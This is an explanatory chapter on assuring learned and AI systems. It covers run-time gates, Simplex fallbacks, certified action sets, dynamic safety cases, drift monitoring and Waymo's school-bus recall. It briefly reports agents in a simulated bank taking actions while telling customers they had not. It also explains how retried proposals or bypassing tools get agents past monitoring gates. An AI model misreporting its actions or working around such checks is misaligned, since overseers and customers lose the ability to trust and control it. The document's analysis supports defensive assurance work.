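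When agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's input. If another company runs the first agent and changes its model or prompt, the second agent can behave differently even though its own operator has changed nothing, as with the ward monitor that relied on another vendor's risk scores. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of separate components can't establish how such a system behaves, and that testers have to examine whole sequences of actions. Of the 262 papers it reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

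### What the baseline should include

Huyut concludes that banks should validate the model and harness as a pair. For an agent, the pair includes parts that the operator doesn't fully control.

| Part | Who can change it | Would change control notice? | What the baseline should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff, or code that assembles the prompt | Yes, if reviewers check the assembled text | The full text the model receives |
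| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit a source or send a message | Rarely | Permitted sources, the search method and copies of the documents used in tests |
| Memory | The agent, and users through their requests | No | Rules for storing and deleting entries, a size limit and the memory used in tests |
| Tools | The operator, the supplier and sometimes the agent | Not if the supplier changes a tool behind the same interface | Versions, permissions and whether the agent may add tools |
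| Other agents | Their operators | Not if another company runs them | Their versions and what they may send |
| Retries | The operator, or a user who asks again | Only for the operator's setting | The number of attempts and how the harness picks an answer |
| Computation per answer | The operator and often the user | Only for the default | Every permitted setting |

The harness is ordinary software, so engineers can store its exact version, compare it with the approved one and review every edit. They can detect a change this way, but an edit to a prompt affects behaviour through the weights, so they usually have to run tests to find out how the system's behaviour has changed.

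Freezing memory or retrieved documents would often defeat their purpose, but the baseline can state what may be added to them. The operator can also repeat Al-Tawaha and colleagues' procedure at intervals, running fixed prompts with a copy of the current memory and with an empty one. If the results get worse, the operator can restore an earlier copy.

Each adjustable setting also multiplies the testing required. Three levels of reasoning effort, two system prompts and five sets of tools make 30 combinations. Testing each combination on the 300,000 prompts needed to support a limit of one failure in 100,000 would take 9 million runs. Operators therefore have a good reason to offer fewer settings in products where a failure could do serious harm.

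### Whether safety belongs to the model

If behaviour depends this much on what surrounds the model, a model probably cannot be called safe on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued this, with a few exceptions, in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which may be an ordinary message asking someone to click on a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They concluded that defences against misuse should be mostly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

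Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context, and that developers should train models to refuse requests for them. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures work best when applied to the model and others when applied to the system or its surroundings, so a general rule against either is unhelpful.

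The strongest argument for paying attention to the model itself is that it may contain dangerous knowledge. If a model's weights contain a workable method for making a disease more dangerous, anyone who copies the weights gets the method without the developer's filters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such information is already on the internet and that the hard steps take place in a laboratory. Whether this is a good answer depends on how much help a particular model adds, so a judgement made in 2024 may not hold for later models.

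The experiments in this section support distinguishing what a model can do from what it does. The weights limit what the model can do in any harness, while the harness affects how much of that ability appears and how readily the model refuses. If a developer could show that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge, the finding would hold in every harness, at least until someone fine-tuned the model or gave it the missing information. But this is hard to show, because an ability that appears in one harness may not appear in another. A high refusal rate is easier to measure but less likely to hold in a different harness, as the coding agent's drop from 99.4% to 54.4% shows.

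A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control the harnesses other people build, so its safety case must depend largely on what the model can't do. A company that runs the model itself can also add a separate check on the model's decisions before they take effect.

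## Checking each action at run time

A run-time gate is a separate component that checks each action a system proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Engineers can build one from ordinary software even when the system it checks is a neural network with billions of weights. If the gate is good enough, the safety case may not need any evidence that the network itself is safe.

### The case for assuring the gate

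It is hard to show that a learned model is safe, and fine-tuning can make the evidence out of date. By contrast, a conventional program that stops a vehicle in front of an obstacle has a written requirement, readable code and a fixed version. If that program can prevent every dangerous action, engineers can concentrate on verifying it and treat the model as untrusted.

In some fields, a run-time check may be the only realistic route to approval. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Gap* that neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's airworthiness criteria, because they are complex and might keep learning in use. The paper applies assurance arguments to a neural controller with a run-time check around it.

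A gate could also make updates easier. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) discusses F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft. The standard's developers want the FAA to accept that a manufacturer whose monitors meet it can keep improving the complex part of the aircraft without recertifying the whole vehicle.

Run-time checking assumes that checking an action is easier than choosing one. That is plausible for an aircraft. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that navigating from one place to another is far more complex than predicting whether the aircraft will stay safe for a short time. But Cofer warns that engineers may not be able to define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the learned part, in which case run-time checking would not make verification easier.

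### The Simplex architecture

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers proposed in the 1990s as a way to upgrade controllers safely while a system was running. It works in a cycle, often many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as accelerating.
2. A monitor measures the state of the system. For a vehicle, this might be its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
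3. A switching rule determines whether a simpler controller, the fallback, could still bring the system to safety after that action.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over.

The fallback doesn't have to perform the system's task well. A vehicle's fallback may only be able to brake, so it couldn't complete a trip, but engineers can assure it by conventional methods.

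Engineers also have to choose what to monitor. Cofer lists the learned part's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the whole system, such as an aircraft's position on the runway. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly use separate guards in their safety-case templates for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Monitoring the state of the whole system gives the most direct evidence of safety, because the learned part may respond safely to an unfamiliar input or dangerously to a familiar one.

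### A braking example

Suppose a learned controller drives a delivery cart at 10 metres per second towards a parked lorry. The brakes can slow the cart by 5 metres per second every second, and the gate checks a new proposal every half second. At speed v, with braking b, the cart needs

stopping distance = v² / (2b)

which at 10 m/s is 100/10 = 10 metres.

Once the gate allows an action, the cart will carry it out for the next half second, so the gate has to calculate where the cart will be at the next check, how fast it will be moving, and whether it could still stop from there.

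| Proposal | Distance covered before the next check | Speed at the next check | Distance then needed to stop | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |
| Hold speed | 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m |
| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 4.75 m | 9 m/s | 8.1 m | 12.85 m |

If the lorry is 16 metres away, the gate can allow the cart to hold its speed but not to accelerate at 2 m/s². The gate allows only actions that leave enough room to stop, so the fallback will still work at the next check, whatever the controller proposes then.

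A simpler gate might only check whether the cart can stop now. The cart needs 10 metres to stop and the lorry is 10.5 metres away, so this gate would let it accelerate. Half a second later the cart would be 5.25 metres from the lorry at 11 m/s. Even with full braking from that point, it would hit the lorry at about 8 m/s. The gate therefore has to switch while recovery is still possible, which can be well before anything looks wrong.

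Switching too early is also a problem, because a cart that brakes 40 metres from every obstacle will make few deliveries. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a trade-off between safety and efficiency and uses reinforcement learning to find a switching policy. A learned policy may strike a better balance, but it puts a learned component where the safety argument needs an assured one. Engineers could avoid this by keeping a fixed rule like the cart's and letting the learned policy switch earlier than that rule requires, but never later.

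A gate can also adjust an action instead of rejecting it. At 16 metres the cart could safely accelerate at up to about 0.87 m/s², so a "safety filter" would replace the proposed 2 m/s² with 0.87. This interferes less with the controller than braking hard.

### Trials with learned controllers

Collins Aerospace and its partners tested a gate on a system for taxiing aircraft, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centreline, and the steering followed that estimate, so a bad estimate could steer the aircraft off the taxiway.

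The gate made its own estimates from GPS, conventional image processing that detects the painted line, and inertial sensors. It used the estimate with the highest confidence, predicted how far the aircraft would stray, and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. The team generated this decision software from formal specifications, along with proofs that it was correct.

The team trained the network badly to provoke failures. One version was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases and maintained safety. These were individual demonstrations with a known kind of defect, so they show that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

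The team included the slow-down command so that the aircraft wouldn't stop needlessly on the runway, where it could block another aircraft. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. An aircraft in the air can't stop, so it needs a fallback such as a return route, which is harder to assure than brakes.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a safety filter in flight. They trained neural networks in simulation to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it. They then used the networks to fly quadrotors (small four-rotor drones) inside a cage, imitating the motion of spacecraft. The networks had no further training for the drones and had not trained with the filter's rules in force.

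At each step the filter chose the action closest to the network's proposal that satisfied all six of its safety constraints. One is the cart's rule in another form: the spacecraft may not approach faster than

√(2 × maximum acceleration × gap)

With the paper's acceleration of 0.078 m/s², this allows 2.8 m/s across a gap of 50 metres. A separate constraint on speed near the target allows only about 0.32 m/s there, which leaves a wide margin if the braking figure is wrong.

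Dunlap and colleagues report that the networks and the filter were robust to real-world disturbances. But a motion-capture system tracked the quadrotors, so the trial did little to test how the filter performs with poor measurements. The laboratory also ran a second filter to keep the quadrotors from hitting the walls or one another.

### Replacing the learned part

In both trials the gate's rules did not refer to how the network worked, which suggests that engineers could replace the network without changing the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out when this is true in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a September 2026 draft that has not been peer reviewed. They call the learned part the generator, because it generates proposals, and their guarantee has three conditions.

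The first condition is that nothing bypasses the gate. The generator can affect the system only by submitting a proposal, and the gate checks every proposal regardless of what the generator reports about it. A gate that skipped the calculation whenever the generator reported high confidence would break this condition.

The system also needs an assured fallback. Engineers must show at design time that the fallback keeps the system safe whenever it takes over, provided the earlier checks were sound. The residual design risk, η, is the chance that this evidence is wrong.

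Finally, the gate has to work out a certified set, a set of permitted actions that contains no unsafe one. An action counts as unsafe here if it breaks a safety rule or leaves the fallback unable to recover. For the cart at 16 metres, the set contains every acceleration up to 0.87 m/s². If αₜ is an upper limit on the chance that the set at check t contains any unsafe action, then over T checks

chance of a safety violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

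A violation requires either a faulty set at some check or a fault in the design evidence, so adding the probabilities of these faults gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, even if the faults aren't independent.

Suppose the cart makes half-hour trips, with 3,600 checks in each. If the chance of a faulty set is at most one in 10 million per check, the checks add at most 0.00036 to the chance of a violation per trip. Adding the design risk of 0.0001 gives an upper limit of 0.00046, or about one violation in 2,200 trips.

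The formula does not refer to the generator, so the cart's maker could fine-tune the controller or replace it halfway through a trip without changing the limit. A worse controller would propose more actions outside the set, so the cart would brake more often and deliver less.

The design risk η has to hold for every possible generator, however often it triggers the brakes. Suppose the brakes fail in one of every 10,000 activations. If the old controller triggers them once per trip and a new one triggers them 100 times, the risk per trip rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The maker has to calculate η for the worst case or limit the number of activations, perhaps by ending the trip after the third.

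Wan and colleagues also don't explain how engineers should determine which actions are safe or produce the design-time evidence, and they report no experiments. Their result is useful mainly as a list of what a maker must establish before claiming that an update needs no new safety argument.

### Repeated proposals

Many gates don't calculate a set of safe actions. They test each proposal as it arrives, for instance by running a simulation or asking a second model whether it looks safe. Suppose such a gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals. That sounds tolerable, but a planner whose proposal fails usually submits another. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one in n tries is

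1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The planner doesn't need to be looking for a weakness in the gate. Trying different proposals until one passes is enough, and the harnesses around language models often work this way.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. The chance stays at 5% if the gate errs on either all the proposals or none of them. If its errors never coincide, the chance reaches 50% after 10 tries. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related can keep the total at or below 5% by allowing at most 10 tries and requiring an error rate of at most 0.5% for each.

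A certified set avoids the problem. The gate determines the set without relying on the proposals, so another proposal can't add an unsafe action to it. Safety filters like Dunlap and colleagues' have this property, as long as the gate has the system's true state and a correct model of how the system moves.

### What the gate cannot observe

A gate rarely has an exact measurement of the true state. If the cart's distance sensor is accurate to within one metre, a reading of 16 metres means the lorry may be only 15 metres away. The gate should permit only actions that are safe at every distance from 15 to 17 metres, so the cart may hold its speed but not accelerate at all. If the sensor is accurate only to within two metres, the cart has to slow down. As long as the gate uses the right margin of error, a less accurate sensor makes the cart less useful but not less safe.

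That margin is easy to get wrong when there are several measurements. Wan and colleagues point out that if a system tracks 13 quantities, each with an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals will be right only 51% of the time. They recommend calculating the certified set deterministically, so that the only statistical risk at run time is that the true state lies outside the margin. If the chance of this at any point in a trip is 0.0001, and the design risk is also 0.0001, the limit for the cart falls to 0.0002.

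Some situations produce the same sensor readings however carefully the gate measures, so it cannot tell them apart. Suppose the readings are the same on a dry road and on ice, but holding speed is safe only on the dry road. If the gate allows the cart to hold speed 95% of the time on the dry road, which makes the cart useful, it will also wrongly allow it 95% of the time on ice. Wan and colleagues prove that no decision rule avoids this, and that collecting more of the same readings doesn't help. A sensor that partly distinguishes ice from dry road reduces the conflict between usefulness and safety only to the extent that its readings differ between the two surfaces.

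Engineers can still exclude the dangerous case in advance by keeping the cart indoors when it's near freezing. They can also permit only actions that are safe on both dry and icy roads, or hand control to a fallback that is safe on both. Full braking designed for a dry road would not qualify, because the cart would need much more room to stop on ice.

### The dependability view

Bloomfield and Rushby make the general case for gates, which they call guards. In their dependability perspective, engineers should trust AI components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems that they can assure conventionally. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to look for evidence about the AI itself, as engineers do under aviation's learning assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between the two and lean towards dependability, because critical components need to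 be understood almost completely and nobody understands a large network that well.

Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays in a given block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, so the guard needs no machine learning.

A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from a learned perception system. If perception misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same system's output will miss her too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification, from vehicle to "other" and later to bicycle, and never determined her path, so even a perfect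 braking rule would have been of little use.

A guard could instead use radar and conventional software to brake before a collision. But forward collisions are only one kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. Emergency braking is also abrupt, and a guard may brake unnecessarily if it mistakes a cardboard box for a solid obstacle.

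They therefore suggest layers like those in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second corrects deviations, and an assured third system can shut it down. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system with a different design. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call that calculation naive, since a scene that causes one system to fail may well cause the other to fail too. The middle layer only has to make emergency braking acceptably rare, while the assured brake still has to provide the safety.

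It may be easier to change the system's task. A shuttle bus that shares a road with pedestrians needs sophisticated perception to recognise them, while one on its own track may not need learned perception. This makes the system somewhat less useful, but it allows a guard that engineers can assure.

### Guarantees for general-purpose AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending quantitative guarantees to AI systems in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The cart, whose task is much narrower, has a small version of each in the equations of motion, the rule against hitting the lorry and the calculation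 in the table.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar research agenda for vehicles and drones. Large models would help build an explicit description of the surroundings, with objects, positions and rules that other software can check, but would not control the vehicle directly. A Simplex layer would monitor the controller and switch to a verified one when necessary. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between sensor data and the concepts in such a description is often incomplete in open environments. A proof based on the description would have the same gap.

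The objection to going further is that many tasks given to language models have neither a checkable specification nor a safe fallback. Software can't check compliance with a rule like "do not give harmful advice" the way it checks a stopping distance. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard enforcing broad ethical principles would need AI to interpret each situation, so it could provide only weak assurance.

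Choosing the fallback is just as difficult. Declining to answer is harmless if somebody wants a recipe, but not if they are asking how to help a choking child. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. The warehouse cart is an easy case because it rarely hurts anyone while stationary.

This objection is convincing for open conversation but much less so for agents that act through tools. A bank's agent can move money only by calling a payment tool with an amount and an account number, and ordinary software can check both without interpreting the conversation. The bank could require that refunds go only to an account it already has on file and add up to no more than €200 per customer per day. If a request breaks the rule, the fallback is to pass it to a member of staff.

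Wan and colleagues' conditions show how such a rule could fail. If the agent can also run its own programs with access to the bank's database, it can bypass the gate. The gate could wrongly allow an action if it relies on the agent's claim that a customer has consented. Agents in Huyut's simulated bank sometimes took an action and told the customer they had not, so the gate should check consent against the bank's own records. The limit also has to apply to the day's total, because ten refunds of €200 would each pass a limit on single payments.

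In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious system of this kind, which their company, MSBAI, built for engineering and space operations. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits before it reaches a tool, and validated physics software makes the final decision. Language models only translate people's requests and help people review evidence. *GURU* contrasts this design with harnesses in which a model's proposals go to the same model or a second one for approval, because the approver may have the same blind spots.

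In the company's own tests on aircraft shapes the system hadn't seen before, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%. This measures how well the workflow does its job, not how reliably the gate stops dangerous actions. The design also relies on physics as an independent reference. A bank can use its account records in the same way, but most conversations have no such reference.

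Some other products of language models can be checked independently. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it doesn't matter how a model came up with a plan or a piece of code if a conventionally assured tool can verify the result. When the tool finds a fault, it can report the fault to the model, which tries again until the result passes. This is safe if the tool never accepts a bad result. But if the tool is only a set of tests that misses 5% of faulty programs, repeated tries create the same problem as they do for the gate that tests proposals one at a time.

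A rule can restrict an email agent to approved recipients, but it can't determine whether a message will mislead them. To check the text, developers have to use another learned model as a filter, and the filter's error rate depends partly on what the first model tends to write. A company that fine-tunes its chatbot therefore has to retest the filter with the new version, while a bank that replaces its agent can keep its evidence about a rule such as a refund limit.

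## Monitoring in service and keeping the safety case current

A run-time gate checks one action at a time. An operator can also count outcomes over thousands of actions and compare the totals with the claims in the safety case. Operation produces evidence about the exact version in use, from inputs that no tester chose, whereas conventional assurance relies mostly on evidence that engineers gathered before release.

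### From self-adapting software to dynamic safety cases

Engineers whose programs depended on services run by other companies developed the idea. In his 2011 keynote, *The fading boundary between development time and run time*, Ghezzi argued that requirements, surroundings and patterns of use keep changing in ways developers can't predict or control. Some of these changes leave no time to fix the software offline. He wanted programs to keep a model of themselves while running, update it from monitoring data, check whether they still met their requirements and adapt if they didn't.

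Suppose an online shop must complete 98% of its orders. Each order needs a stock check, which works 99.5% of the time, and an outside payment service, which works 99% of the time. If failures are independent, 0.995 × 0.99, or 98.5%, of orders go through. Then the payment service's success rate drops to 97.5%. The shop's software puts the new figure into its model, gets 97.0%, and switches to another payment company without anyone editing the code. Ghezzi used probabilistic model checking, which does this kind of calculation for systems with many more steps and branches. He concentrated on reliability and performance, which a program can often measure for itself.

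Rushby had already applied similar thinking to approval in *Runtime Certification* (2008). Certifiers traditionally expect to see the software and all its evidence in final form, which is impossible if a system assembles or changes some of its functions while running. He proposed that certifiers instead examine an explicit argument, and that monitors supply some of its evidence during operation.

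In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli used the term "dynamic safety case" for one that is kept current in service. Engineers identify where the case is uncertain, monitor data that bear on those points, analyse how the data change their confidence, and respond. The response may change what the software's owner claims about it without changing the software, for instance by withdrawing it from some conditions. A dynamic safety case can therefore cover a learned system with frozen weights.

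### An assumption, an indicator, a threshold and an action

The safety case for the airline's fault-report sorter, the language model that puts mechanics' written reports into 40 categories, would include several assumptions about how the sorter is used. For each assumption, the airline chooses an indicator, which is a measurement that should change if the assumption becomes false. It also sets a threshold and decides what to do when the indicator crosses it. The figures here are invented.

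| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misfiles no more than 2% of reports | Errors in a random sample that a mechanic sorts again | 13 errors in 390 reports | Return to manual sorting and find the cause |
| Reports resemble those in the test set | Share of reports that a detector flags as unfamiliar | Twice the share in testing | Label some of the new reports and retest |
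| Mechanics notice a wrong category | Share of deliberately planted errors that they correct | Below 90% | Stop counting their checks as a safeguard |
| The approved version is running | Version number of the model and prompt | Any difference | Restore the approved version |

Bloomfield and colleagues build their templates around "defeaters", reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Thirteen errors in 390 reports would rebut the claim about misfiling. A rise in unfamiliar reports would only undercut it, because the model may be sorting them correctly. The airline can therefore retest the model before taking it out of use.

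The airline should decide beforehand what it will do if monitoring gives an awkward reading, because the owner of a popular system has reasons to explain such readings away. In April 2025, OpenAI had no agreed rule for how to respond to its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs can work immediately because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. One common kind converts each report into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the lists for the training reports, and flags the report if the distance exceeds a limit. The limit determines how many false alarms the airline gets and how many unfamiliar reports the detector misses.

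If the airline receives 1,000 reports a week and ten describe something new, a low limit might catch nine of the ten and also flag 50 ordinary reports. A high limit might catch six and flag ten ordinary ones. The low limit is clearly better if a mechanic just sorts the flagged reports by hand. If each flag instead stopped a car in traffic, the low limit's 50 needless stops might cause more harm than the high limit's three extra misses.

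Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, monitor the operating conditions as well as the model. Their example is a self-parking car that detects pedestrians with a neural network. They trace hazards, such as a hidden pedestrian, to conditions the car can measure, including fog, rain, light and its own speed. A Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities, combines these measurements with evidence about the model and its data. While the car drives, the Bayesian network estimates how likely the detector is to behave correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

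The estimate's accuracy depends on the probabilities and boundaries used to produce it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulated drives to refine the limits of the operational design domain automatically. Two of their published rules contradict each other. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside the domain, while the other puts it inside if there is little or no rain. Engineers would have to find such conflicts before a car acted on the rules.

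### How long it takes to notice drift

Drift can be a change in the inputs or in the correct answers. If the airline buys a new type of aircraft, mechanics will send reports unlike the old ones, and a detector may flag them. If the airline moves cabin-pressure warnings to a different category, the reports will look the same but the correct answer will have changed. A detector that monitors only inputs can't find this, so someone has to label a sample of recent reports and compare the labels with the model's answers.

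Suppose the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The airline accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of labelled reports it needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04, n is about 390. At the old rate, the airline would expect about eight errors in a sample of this size, and 13 or more would trigger the alarm. If a mechanic labels ten reports a week, collecting the sample takes 39 weeks. At 1,000 reports a week, a model whose error rate had risen to 4% would make 780 extra errors in that time.

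| Accepted chance of a false alarm | Labelled reports needed | Time at ten a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 296 | 30 weeks |
| 5% | 390 | 39 weeks |
| 1% | 602 | 60 weeks |

Large changes are much easier to notice. If the error rate jumped to 8%, about 70 labelled reports, or seven weeks' work, would be enough to detect it. The airline could also find the doubling in a month by labelling 100 reports a week. But extra labelling staff can't help where the right answer takes months to appear, as with the lung diseases that Fibresolve helps to diagnose.

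The 5% chance of a false alarm also applies only to a single test. An airline that runs a separate test every month has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. If it tested each of the 40 categories separately, the chance would be 87% in a single round. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will probably start ignoring alarms, so the airline has to require stronger evidence before raising one, which delays detection of real changes.

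A running score uses the labels more efficiently than a fresh test each month. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the airline adds 0.69 to the score for every error and subtracts 0.02 for every correct answer, but never lets the score fall below zero. Each step is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability at the new rate to its probability at the old one. The score falls back after a few scattered errors, while a lasting rise in the error rate pushes it over its limit. The airline must still choose that limit, and a higher one again means fewer false alarms and later detection.

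### Indicators and reporting for driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars have taken this practice furthest. The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, in 2020. It calls for a safety case and for safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the case. For example, a maker might claim that its cars almost always leave at least 1.5 metres when they pass a pedestrian, and count how often they don't. If the count exceeds the threshold, the claim has failed, even if nobody was hurt.

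Indicators like this are useful because serious accidents are too rare to rely on for monitoring. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, cars with Waymo's robotaxi driving system covered about two million miles a week in October 2025. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet covering that distance would have one death about every 46 weeks. A maker that relied on deaths would learn very slowly whether its cars were worse than human drivers.

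International rules now require monitoring too. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulation adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers must present a safety case. They must also run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product and report on the product's performance after deployment, according to UN News (2026). The draft required makers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

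A session record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. That is reasonable when nobody can list in advance every situation the system will face, but the outcome then depends on how honestly makers choose their indicators and how closely regulators read the reports.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the problem.

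Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus, and the car moved off. The feature that made the car move, like the cockpit radio routine, was old and nobody had edited it.

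Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. In October, engineers analysed a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release. Waymo validated a change that stopped the car from prioritising traffic flow over staying still for the bus, and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. On 2 December the company decided to call the change a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

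Evidence also came from outside Waymo. The school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras gave the public a count of illegal passes that Waymo did not control. NHTSA had also opened an investigation on 17 October, after a case in Atlanta.

On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since Waymo reported its update on 5 November. Some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet, because the installation ran until 17 November. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a district car park for a four-hour test with seven buses. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

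At least one later case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. A safety case that relied on remote assistants would need an indicator that covers their mistakes as well as the software's, such as a count of every such pass, whatever its cause.

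In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The regulator said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The later incidents show that the November change was not enough to support the wider claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses, but NHTSA has yet to establish the causes, so the change may still have corrected the fault it was written for.

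The 3/n rule gives an idea of how much evidence that claim needs. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If the figure is 3,000 and the safety case allows one violation in 10,000 encounters, Waymo needs 30,000 clean encounters, or ten weeks of driving, to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit. Four hours in a car park can't provide nearly that many. Several months without a citation are much better evidence, though schools close in summer and police can cite only the violations that somebody records.

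Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Austin's cameras still record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, but nobody can check Waymo's claim from the totals without knowing how often each group encounters a bus. As a rough guide, Waymo's cars had 24 violations in half a school year, compared with about 3,500 by all drivers, so they would have a better record only if they accounted for more than about 0.7% of the encounters.

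When an indicator fails, an operator can narrow the conditions of use before it has a fix. Waymo did this in two other recalls in 2026. When its cars risked driving into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. NHTSA records that all affected cars had this interim update by 20 April. When cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. Austin's school district asked for a similar restriction, a halt from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days, but Waymo refused. The company may have had good reason, but its case for continuing would have been easier to judge if it had published beforehand how many violations would make it stop.

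### Safety cases for deployed general-purpose models

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) extends these methods from driverless cars to the most capable general-purpose models. It proposes a management system that links each claim in a developer's safety case to its evidence and to safety performance indicators. When an indicator crosses its threshold or the model changes, the system identifies the claims that need review, and people revise the argument.

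The paper applies its proposal to a template for arguing that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks. The argument relies on the model failing test tasks that stand in for real attacks. Since a better harness can make the claim false, useful indicators would include scores with the newest harnesses and reports of misuse. The proposal is a design with a worked template, so it doesn't show that the indicators would give a warning in time.

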